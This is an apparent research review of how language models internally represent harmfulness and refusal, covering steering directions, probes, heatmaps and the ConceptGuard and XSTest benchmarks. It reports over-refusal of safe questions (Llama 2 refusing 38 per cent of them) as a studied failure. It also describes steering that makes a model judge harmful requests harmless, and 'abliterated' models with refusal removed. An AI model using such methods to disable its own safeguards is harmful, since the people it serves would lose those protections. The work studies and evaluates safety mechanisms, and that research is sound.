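### Steering the answer to a question about harm

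Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the difference in means at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction from the difference in means at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94 per cent with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction.

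Both directions cause refusals, so distinguishing them required a task in which they would have opposite effects. Each request was followed by a question, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and an instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer "Certainly" more often, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is better evidence than the low cosine similarity that the two directions are distinct, because it shows that they affect the model's output differently.

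The two interventions differ in position as well as direction, which complicates the comparison. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the question and the template, because it had almost no effect when they added it only to the instruction. The refusal direction may also just make the word "No" more likely, which would fit their view that it represents a surface signal.

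This affects the position results less. The researchers made a direction from each of several neighbouring tokens and added each direction to the same part of the prompt. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the end of the instruction changed the model's judgement most.

Even this harmfulness direction depends partly on topic. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction in Qwen2 for each category of harm. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, whereas the corresponding refusal directions had a similarity of 0.89. Each harmfulness direction probably reflects both what harmful requests have in common and the subject of its own examples.

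A steering test supports this. Subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model judge requests in that category harmless in up to 100 per cent of cases. The direction for adult content did equally well, but the one for political campaigning reached only 32 per cent. A harmfulness vector built from cybercrime requests therefore may not represent harm in general.

### Harmfulness is not confined to one token

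Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that harm and refusal could overlap in other ways. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained to predict text, and a version trained further as an assistant. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests at the point where the assistant begins its answer, so harmfulness can be read there too.

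Most assistants refuse most harmful requests, so a probe at that point might detect refusal rather than harmfulness. But the probes also worked on the base models, and further training didn't systematically improve them. The feed-forward networks' contribution to refusal did increase in all 18 pairs.

Weng and colleagues measured that contribution by converting a hidden state into scores for possible next words and comparing refusal words with compliance words:

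R(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z_r and z_c are the scores of the refusal and compliance words. The change in R when a layer adds its update shows how far the update favours refusal. The response to harm is the average change for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23 per cent of the feed-forward networks' positive contributions in the median base model and 64 per cent in the median assistant.

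They also tested six models that write out their reasoning before answering. Harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The feed-forward contributions to refusal stayed weak until the answer began, when their sum over all layers jumped to a median of 16.76. The two positions in the earlier study therefore probably differ in degree, with harm readable at many tokens and refusal concentrated just before the answer.

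Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, offers a possible reason why refusal is so prominent there. He used the participation ratio to estimate how many directions account for most of the variation at a position. The ratio is 4 if four directions vary equally and the rest don't vary at all. It was between 8.6 and 14.7 near the end of the template in four models, and above 33 among tokens of the text itself in the three models he reports. When fewer directions account for most of the variation, differences in the coming reply can make up more of it, and a cosine similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 can more easily arise by chance.

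### One added word in 96 prompts

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, separated the effect of an alarming word from the effect of the request around it. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden". Each pair had one harm word and one neutral word of matched length, and the researchers added each word to the end of every prompt. For prompt p and pair w, they subtracted the hidden state with the neutral word from the state with the harm word. This gave 96 × 24 = 2,304 differences, which they split into four parts:

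D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

The shared part μ is the average over all prompts and pairs. The prompt part A is the average for one prompt minus μ, and the word part B is the average for one pair minus μ. The interaction I is what remains for a particular prompt and pair after subtracting μ, A and B.

For example, suppose there are two prompts and two word pairs, and each difference is a single number. If the differences for the two pairs are 7 and 1 in the first prompt and 3 and 1 in the second, the overall average is 3. The prompts average 4 and 2, so their parts, measured from the overall average, are +1 and −1. The pairs average 5 and 1, so their parts are +2 and −2. For the first prompt and first pair, the overall average and the two parts add up to 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. The actual difference is 7, so the interaction is 1.

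In Qwen3.5-4B, the researchers read a late layer at the last two tokens before the answer. At the first of these, the parts had the following shares of the total squared length:

| Part | Share |
|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts and pairs | 0.30 |
| Prompt | 0.32 |
| Word | 0.15 |
| Interaction | 0.23 |

The shared part was twice as large as the word part, so different harm words changed the state in a similar way. For 21 of the 24 pairs, the average change had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the shared part. The exceptions were the pairs with "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade".

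At the word's own token, by contrast, 70 to 88 per cent of the difference was specific to the word. Differences there barely predicted whether the harm word would make the model refuse more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 just before the answer. The researchers calculated the 0.65 correlation on prompts and words that they hadn't used to find the shared direction. They first removed the average effect of each prompt and each word, so the correlation doesn't merely reflect some words or prompts causing more refusals than others.

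Causal attention can't explain the low correlation at the word's token, because the word came last and its state could draw on the whole prompt. Its position is essentially the same as the end of the instruction in Zhao and colleagues' study. Both results show little sign of refusal at that position and much more after the template.

But Zhang and colleagues measured refusal rather than harmfulness, using a separate model to check each response for a statement that the assistant couldn't or wouldn't comply. The added word had no role in the request, so the request was presumably no more harmful with "bomb" than with "garden". The shared direction could therefore represent an unnecessary reaction to a word. It could also partly represent harm if the model took "bomb" as part of the request. Adding Zhao and colleagues' question about harm would help distinguish these explanations.

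The word's token does contain some general information about harm words, since the vectors that attention can pass from it to later tokens separated unfamiliar harm words from neutral ones with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. Yet the tokens before the answer attended no more to harm words than to neutral ones, and feed-forward networks produced 73 per cent of the change along the shared direction. The model seems to recognise an alarming word early and later turn this into a tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues examined this mechanism only in Qwen3.5-4B, although the late role of the feed-forward networks agrees with Weng and colleagues' results.

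### What token heatmaps measure

A heatmap that colours each word by its probe score can make harm appear to be located at the alarming words. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, made such maps for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, using the attention output at every token. In a prompt they wrote to cover several harms, phrases such as "confidential company databases" and "client files" scored high on the probe for employment scams. In other texts, "weapons", "chemical" and "attack" scored high on the probe for weapons.

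Many harmless words scored high too. In a set of 300 other prompts, the ten highest-scoring words for weapons included "the" (0.94), "Halifax" and "spokesman". All three were also among the top ten for data theft. Shah and colleagues suggest that the probes may learn patterns of usage in the training data rather than harm.

The training set makes this likely, because each probe had only ten harmful prompts and ten everyday ones. If every token takes the label of its prompt, "the" is labeled harmful whenever it appears in a harmful request. The probes' mean accuracy was 0.90 on test data from the same source as the training data, but 0.65 on other datasets.

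The colours can also exaggerate small differences. For each prompt and layer, the researchers rescaled the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Raw scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would become 0, 0.5 and 1, so the third word would appear in the strongest red even though its raw score was close to zero. The maps therefore show which words in a prompt score highest without showing whether their raw scores are high.

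The heatmaps are consistent with the position results because they measure how closely a token resembles tokens from harmful prompts. "Weapons" can score high both in a request to build weapons and in a question about a museum. The heatmaps would show that a token reflects the harmfulness of the request only if the same word's score changed with the purpose of the request, and the purpose appeared before the word.

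### Change across layers

The layer matters as well as the token. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how closely the last token's state aligned with a harm direction fitted separately at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment for harmful prompts was near zero in roughly the first eight layers and then rose to 0.4 or more. For benign prompts it stayed near zero on average. The researchers report the same pattern in three other model families.

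Other studies place the representation of harm in earlier layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction and kept growing, from a length of 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also caused most refusals in early or middle layers (9 to 13).

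These results may measure different things. If the last token belongs to the chat template, a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts in late layers can include refusal, so the alignment could keep rising after the model has recognised the harm. The directions also differ from layer to layer, so the rise doesn't show that one signal is growing stronger. The overlap between harm and refusal varies by layer too, and *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

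Mohammad and Bayazıt also compared token positions by how well a small classifier could detect harmful prompts from the alignments at all layers. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Model | Last token | Average of the prompt's tokens | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 84.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 83.7 | 79.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 89.3 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The last token scores 2 to 3 points higher than the mean, which fits the argument that later tokens can draw on more of the request. But the first token's score is suspiciously high, since its state can't contain anything about the rest of the prompt. Random directions at the last token also scored 77 to 80. Much of the classifier's success may therefore come from something other than harm, and the last token's small advantage is weak evidence about where a model represents harm.

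### What an average over the name can contain

The average hidden state over the tokens of "phishing" can identify the word and its usual topic, and it probably indicates that the word is alarming. It can also reflect a harmful purpose, but only if the text states that purpose before the word. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the hidden states at those tokens would reveal little about whether the model will refuse, even when the whole request comes before the word.

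A researcher can save three states from a single run of the model: the average over the name's tokens, the state at the end of the instruction and the state at the end of the template. If two requests differ only in a purpose stated after the name, only the last two states can reflect the difference. If the requests differ before the name and only the averages differ clearly, the earlier wording may be the cause rather than harm. If only the states at the end of the template differ clearly, the model may be about to reply differently to requests that it represents as equally harmful.

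## What can a comparison of harmful and benign uses show?

A comparison of averages can show that a concept's vector differs between harmful and benign texts, but not why. The usual method collects texts of both kinds that mention "phishing" and averages the hidden states over the name's tokens in each set. This gives a harmful average H and a benign average B, and researchers report either their cosine similarity or the difference in means:

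d = H − B

The similarity between harmful and benign uses doesn't alone show whether the model detects intent. To attribute a difference to harm, a researcher needs texts that differ in little else, at least one control word, and an intervention on the running model.

### What the similarity leaves open

Suppose the averages for harmful and benign uses are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first coordinate holds everything the mentions share and the second reflects the purpose of the text. Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98. If single mentions vary by about 0.2 in the second coordinate, a probe that uses that coordinate will still classify nearly every mention correctly.

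If the texts differ only in a purpose stated after the name, the two averages are identical, although the model may represent that purpose at later tokens. When asked directly, three chat models in *False Sense of Security* correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the harmful requests in two benchmarks, but probes on their hidden states often failed on unfamiliar datasets. Finding no difference at one position is therefore weak evidence about what the model can work out from the whole request.

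Low similarity is just as ambiguous, because it depends on the baseline. Subtracting (9, 0) from the same two averages lowers their similarity from 0.98 to 0, although the difference between them is still (0, 2).

Comparing difference vectors with one another can also mislead, because two vectors can both be related to harm even when their cosine similarity is low. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed harm directions for four chat models in two ways. One used the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other used the last token of the chat template. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3. Yet each direction separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to vectors computed by the other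 method.

### The texts differ in more than purpose

The harmful instructions in AdvBench all end with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of everyday instructions, usually don't. A classifier that looked only at the last character could therefore separate the two sources almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation from every prompt.

Differences in vocabulary can also separate harmful from benign examples. *False Sense of Security* compared its probes with a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short sequences of words. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out examples from the datasets they were trained on. Naive Bayes scored between 84 and 100 per cent, usually above 95, without using hidden states. The probes' accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they detected intent.

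On new datasets, the probes did much worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained to separate a collection called ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca flagged only 15.2 per cent of AdvBench and 7.5 per cent of HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1.2 and 0 per cent. This may be because the probes had learned to distinguish questions from instructions. AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists of instructions, so such a probe would classify nearly all of it as benign.

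Llorente-Saguer had far more success across datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.982 in 12 small models. The test data included two collections of harmful requests and one of safe but alarming requests, none of which were used in training. Possible reasons for the better result are that both training sets consisted of instructions, that final punctuation was removed, and that AUROC, unlike accuracy, doesn't penalise a badly placed cut-off. These figures alone aren't enough to choose between the two studies, because a signal of harm can exist even if a poorly matched training set leads a probe to detect something else.

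Phrasing seems to matter a lot. The probes in *False Sense of Security* did badly on the cleaned version of AdvBench, which replaces harmful words with harmless ones, but their accuracy mostly recovered after GPT-4o rephrased those texts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share correctly classified as benign rose from 20.6 to 96.0 per cent. But because GPT-4o wrote the rephrased texts, its style could account for some of the improvement.

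### ConceptGuard pairs two uses of one concept

Kale and Harris (2026) built the *ConceptGuard* benchmark around dual-use concepts, so it looks like a natural source of texts for this comparison. They designed it to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour. ConceptGuard tests whether a model stops helping with harmful uses of a concept while still helping with benign ones, whereas earlier benchmarks usually test whether a model forgets one set of facts and remembers an unrelated set.

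The harmful half comes from an existing dataset of harmful prompts with responses by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a broad concept, and two annotators merged narrow labels into wider ones. For each prompt, GPT-5 then wrote a benign question about the same concept and a response of similar length and structure. After filtering, 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts remained. The most common concepts are cybersecurity (302 pairs) and social engineering (219).

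To test a model, Kale and Harris give it one harmful and one benign query for each pair. GPT-5.4 scores the answers to harmful queries for harmfulness and the answers to benign queries for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The contextual separation of concept c is

Sep(c) = HelpScore(c) − HarmScore(c)

The overall score is an average over concepts, weighted by the number of queries. A model that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmfulness has a separation of 0.7. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Every row except the original model involves training on ConceptGuard's texts.

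| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on harmful and benign texts | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| The same, then unlearning by gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The same, then unlearning by RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on benign texts and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on benign texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

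RMU changes the model's hidden states on harmful texts while trying to preserve them on benign ones. It had the highest separation of the four unlearning methods on this model, but only half that of a model that never saw the harmful texts. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the harmful texts less likely, reduced harmfulness further but also made the model much less helpful.

The original model's helpfulness score of 0.26 is oddly low for a chat model answering questions such as how to protect user data. The judge is from the same model family as GPT-5, which wrote the benign training responses. Kale and Harris acknowledge that the judge may score its own family's style more highly, so part of the rise to 0.67 could reflect a change in style. The test queries also come from the training responses, so the scores partly measure memorisation.

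A model that answers every query fully and one that produces nothing useful can both get a separation score of 0. A high score doesn't show how a model distinguishes the queries either, since it could score well by refusing everything that contains "steal" and answering everything that contains "protect". The benchmark measures only outputs, and Kale and Harris report no comparison of hidden states, even for RMU, so their results can't show whether the model represents "phishing" differently in harmful and benign uses.

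### Reusing the pairs for hidden states

The texts themselves could still be useful for such a comparison, but they have a serious flaw, which is that GPT-3.5 wrote all the harmful responses and GPT-5 wrote all the benign ones. A probe could therefore separate them by style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a response. It was correct 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

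Matching length or format doesn't remove these differences. In Sun and colleagues' test with four other models, asking for short, one-paragraph answers lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 93.0 per cent, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4 per cent. Accuracy also stayed above 90 per cent when another model rephrased the responses, so passing both halves of ConceptGuard through one rewriting model would probably leave traces of the original writers.

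The classifier read long passages and had thousands of training examples, so a probe at one name would have less information to use. But style can still affect a name's hidden states, because they can reflect any of the text before the name. For example, one harmful response in ConceptGuard begins "Sure, here's one", while its benign partner starts directly with advice on protecting data.

The queries are a better choice than the responses because GPT-5 wrote both sets, but the harmful and benign queries still differ in other ways. In one pair, the harmful query is a command for a script to "steal sensitive user data", and the benign query is a question about how to "protect sensitive user data". A researcher can average over the same three words in both, but a difference in the averages could come from the verbs before those words or from one query being a command and the other a question.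 Kale and Harris note that the benign texts lean towards defence and education, so the comparison may be between attack and defence.

A broad label can also be missing from the text, which leaves no tokens to average over. In that example, neither query contains the label "cybersecurity". Similarly, the instructions given to GPT-5 assign "computer networks" to a request about bypassing firewalls and "chemical synthesis" to one about synthetic drugs. Comparing the average over "synthetic drugs" in one text with the average over "aspirin" in the other would mostly measure the difference between those words.

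A researcher can keep only the pairs in which both texts contain the same phrase, and report how many concepts remain. Adding the label to every text would ensure that each one has tokens to average, but it might produce unnatural sentences. The researcher would also be averaging over the added label rather than the words that originally expressed the concept.

### XSTest changes fewer words

*XSTest*, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed to detect over-refusal, has much closer contrasts. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe questions for comparison. They made each unsafe question by editing a safe one as little as possible, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Six of the ten question types have one contrast for each safe question, which gives 150 one-to-one pairs. In the other four types, each unsafe question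 is the contrast for two safe ones.

| | ConceptGuard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | GPT-3.5 for harmful responses, GPT-5 for benign ones and all queries | The same researchers for both sides |
| Typical text | Response of about 200 words, plus a short query | One-sentence question |
| Change between partners | Usually most of the wording | Usually a few words |
| Problem when averaging over a name | The concept's label may be missing | The change may come after the shared word |

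Minimal edits remove many confounds, but if the edit comes after the shared word, as it does with "kill", a researcher still has to use the hidden state at a later token, such as the end of the question. An edit can also change both the word's meaning and the purpose of its use. Ending a computer process isn't a benign use of killing, so a difference between those questions would partly reflect two senses of "kill".

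XSTest is particularly useful for finding probes that react to alarming words. The probes in *False Sense of Security* wrongly flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's safe questions. Röttger and colleagues warn that although failing XSTest reveals a weakness, passing it doesn't prove a general strength, partly because it covers only short, simple questions in English.

The same questions can also help separate harm from refusal. Llama 2 70B fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14 per cent without it, though the questions were equally harmless in both cases. A researcher could compute the harmful-minus-benign difference under each condition. If the difference changes with the refusal rate, it may represent refusal more than harm. Because the system prompt also changes the text before each question, the harmful and benign uses being compared need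 the same system prompt.

### A comparison with four averages

Even well-matched texts differ in the words that express the purpose. Putting a control word in place of the concept shows how much of the difference in hidden states those words would cause even without the concept. For example, the harmful frame could be "So that I can rob my neighbour, explain …" and the benign frame "So that I can train my staff, explain …", with "phishing" as the concept and "spreadsheets" as the control word.

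| Word | Harmful frame | Benign frame | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "phishing" | (5, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| "spreadsheets" | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

The usual comparison would report a cosine similarity of 0.976 between the two vectors for "phishing". The similarity for "spreadsheets" is also 0.976, so by this measure the frame affects both words equally. The difference vectors reveal more. Changing the frame adds 2 to the first coordinate for both words, but adds 2 to the second only for "phishing". Subtracting one difference from the other gives

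(2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2)

This remainder is the interaction between word and frame, the part of the change specific to "phishing" compared with "spreadsheets". The design resembles that of Zhang and colleagues, except that they changed the word within each prompt, while here the frame changes around the same word.

The subtraction also removes any harmfulness common to both words. After reading about a plan to rob someone, the model might represent that plan at every later token, including "spreadsheets". That information would be part of (2, 0), so the subtraction would remove it. A result of zero therefore wouldn't show that the model had missed the harmful purpose, so a researcher should also report the control word's difference.

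A third frame can help us interpret that difference. Suppose "spreadsheets" has the vector (3, 1) after "So that I can help my neighbour, explain …". Moving from staff to neighbour then adds (1, 0), though both purposes are benign, and moving from helping to robbing adds another (1, 0). The second change could partly reflect harm, or it could reflect only the different verb. Telling these apart requires several harmful and several benign purposes with different wording.

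The remainder (0, 2) may also reflect something other than harm, such as how predictable the word is. "Phishing" is more predictable than "spreadsheets" after a mention of robbery, and predictability can affect a hidden state. Using "burglary" as the control would reduce this problem but also subtract more of what crimes have in common. It makes sense to use several control words and report the remainder for each.

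The extra subtraction adds noise. If every average covers n independent mentions and each coordinate has variance σ² across mentions, the variance of H − B is 2σ²/n and that of the four-cell remainder is 4σ²/n. With σ = 5, the remainder's standard error is 2 at n = 25, as large as the effect in the example, and 0.5 at n = 400. Using the same frames for both words can reduce the error, because variation that a frame causes in both words cancels.

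### Choosing the texts

A researcher can avoid most of the problems with existing texts by writing new ones. The name should have the same tokens in every text, because the number of tokens alone can change cosine similarity. It should also come at the same position, after a description of the purpose that has the same number of tokens in every text. If the average covers a whole passage, the passages should be equally long. The harmful and benign texts also need the same author, template and punctuation.

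The comparison should include benign purposes that contain alarming words and harmful purposes that don't. For example, "So that I can stop thieves robbing my neighbour" is benign but contains "robbing", while "So that I can read my neighbour's private messages" is harmful but contains no alarming words. If the harmful average is close only to the averages for purposes that mention robbery, it probably reflects vocabulary rather than harm.

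The purpose should come before the name in some texts and after it in others. Only the first order lets the purpose affect the states at the name, while the second provides the code check described earlier. The order also affects the final state of the instruction. "Explain phishing so that I can rob my neighbour" ends with "neighbour" and the benign version with "staff", so their final states differ partly because the words do. With the purpose first, both requests end with "phishing". Computing a direction from one order and testing it on the other therefore keeps it from succeeding on the last word alone.

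Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason to save the hidden states at the end of the instruction and at the end of the chat template, as well as the average over the name's tokens.

Before examining any hidden states, it helps to train a simple word-counting classifier on the texts. If the comparison uses hidden states at the name, the classifier should be given only the words before the name, since later words can't affect those states. If it separates harmful from benign uses in unseen texts as well as a probe does, word counts are enough to explain the probe's success.

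### Checking the result

Researchers should test a probe on concepts that were not in its training data. Otherwise it can learn that particular mentions of phishing or malware are harmful without learning anything general. A researcher could train on four fifths of ConceptGuard's 68 concepts and test on the remaining 14 or so. Both members of a pair must stay on the same side of the split, and closely related concepts, such as cybersecurity and computer networks, should too. Averaging the scores by concept keeps cybersecurity, which supplies 12 per cent of the pairs, from dominating the result.

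Whether a direction also works with new wording has to be tested separately. Zhang and colleagues divided their prompts and word pairs into four groups each. They computed each direction without one group of prompts and one group of word pairs, then tested it on combinations of the prompts and pairs they had left out. The difference pointed the expected way in 95 per cent of these combinations. The same test for harmful and benign purposes would leave out both the concept and the wording of the purpose when computing the direction.

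Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference can arise by chance. Even if the purpose has no effect, two averages will never match exactly. With D coordinates and n independent mentions on each side, the expected squared length of their difference is

2Dσ² / n

For D = 4,096, σ = 0.1 and n = 50, this is about 1.64, so chance alone produces a difference vector roughly 1.28 long. A researcher can randomly swap the harmful and benign labels within each pair and recompute the difference, and do this 999 times. If 9 of the shuffled differences are at least as long as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01.

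Probes need the same check, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of 100 texts perfectly. Only its accuracy on unseen texts is informative. But shuffling the labels can't detect confounds. If every harmful text ends with a full stop and no benign one does, a probe trained on the real labels will be much more accurate on unseen texts than one trained on shuffled labels.

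The averages also need a measure of how much individual mentions vary. One option is to split the harmful mentions randomly into two halves and compute the cosine similarity of the halves' averages. A similarity of 0.95 between harmful and benign averages, each taken over as many mentions as one half, would be unremarkable if the two halves also had a similarity of 0.95, but would suggest a real difference if theirs were 0.99. Plotting the scores of single mentions along d shows whether most of them shift or a few extreme ones account for the result.

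None of these checks shows that the model uses the difference. To test that, a researcher has to change hidden states while the model runs and compare the effect with suitable controls. Zhang and colleagues added their refusal-related direction to the hidden states of the last two tokens before the answer in eight models. At one and a half times the average shift, it raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points. Random directions of the same length changed the rate by at most 2 points.

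Comparing directions of equal length may be unfair, since a random direction could have less effect on the model's output overall. Another test therefore used random directions lengthened until they changed the model's predictions on benign prompts as much as the real direction did. The lengthened random directions still affected refusal less than the real direction in every model.

A researcher can test whether d represents harm by adding it at "phishing" in a benign request and then asking the model whether the request could cause harm, much as Zhao and colleagues did with their own directions. More refusals alone wouldn't be enough evidence. Adding d at "spreadsheets" as well would show whether the effect is specific to the concept. If the model's judgement changes equally for both words, d probably represents something general about the frame.

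Another check is to repeat the comparison on an "abliterated" model, whose weights have been edited to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful and benign requests were about as separable in such models as in their ordinary counterparts, with AUROCs differing by at most 0.003. If a difference at "phishing" also remains after the edit, the removed direction can't be producing it, although the wording of the texts still could.
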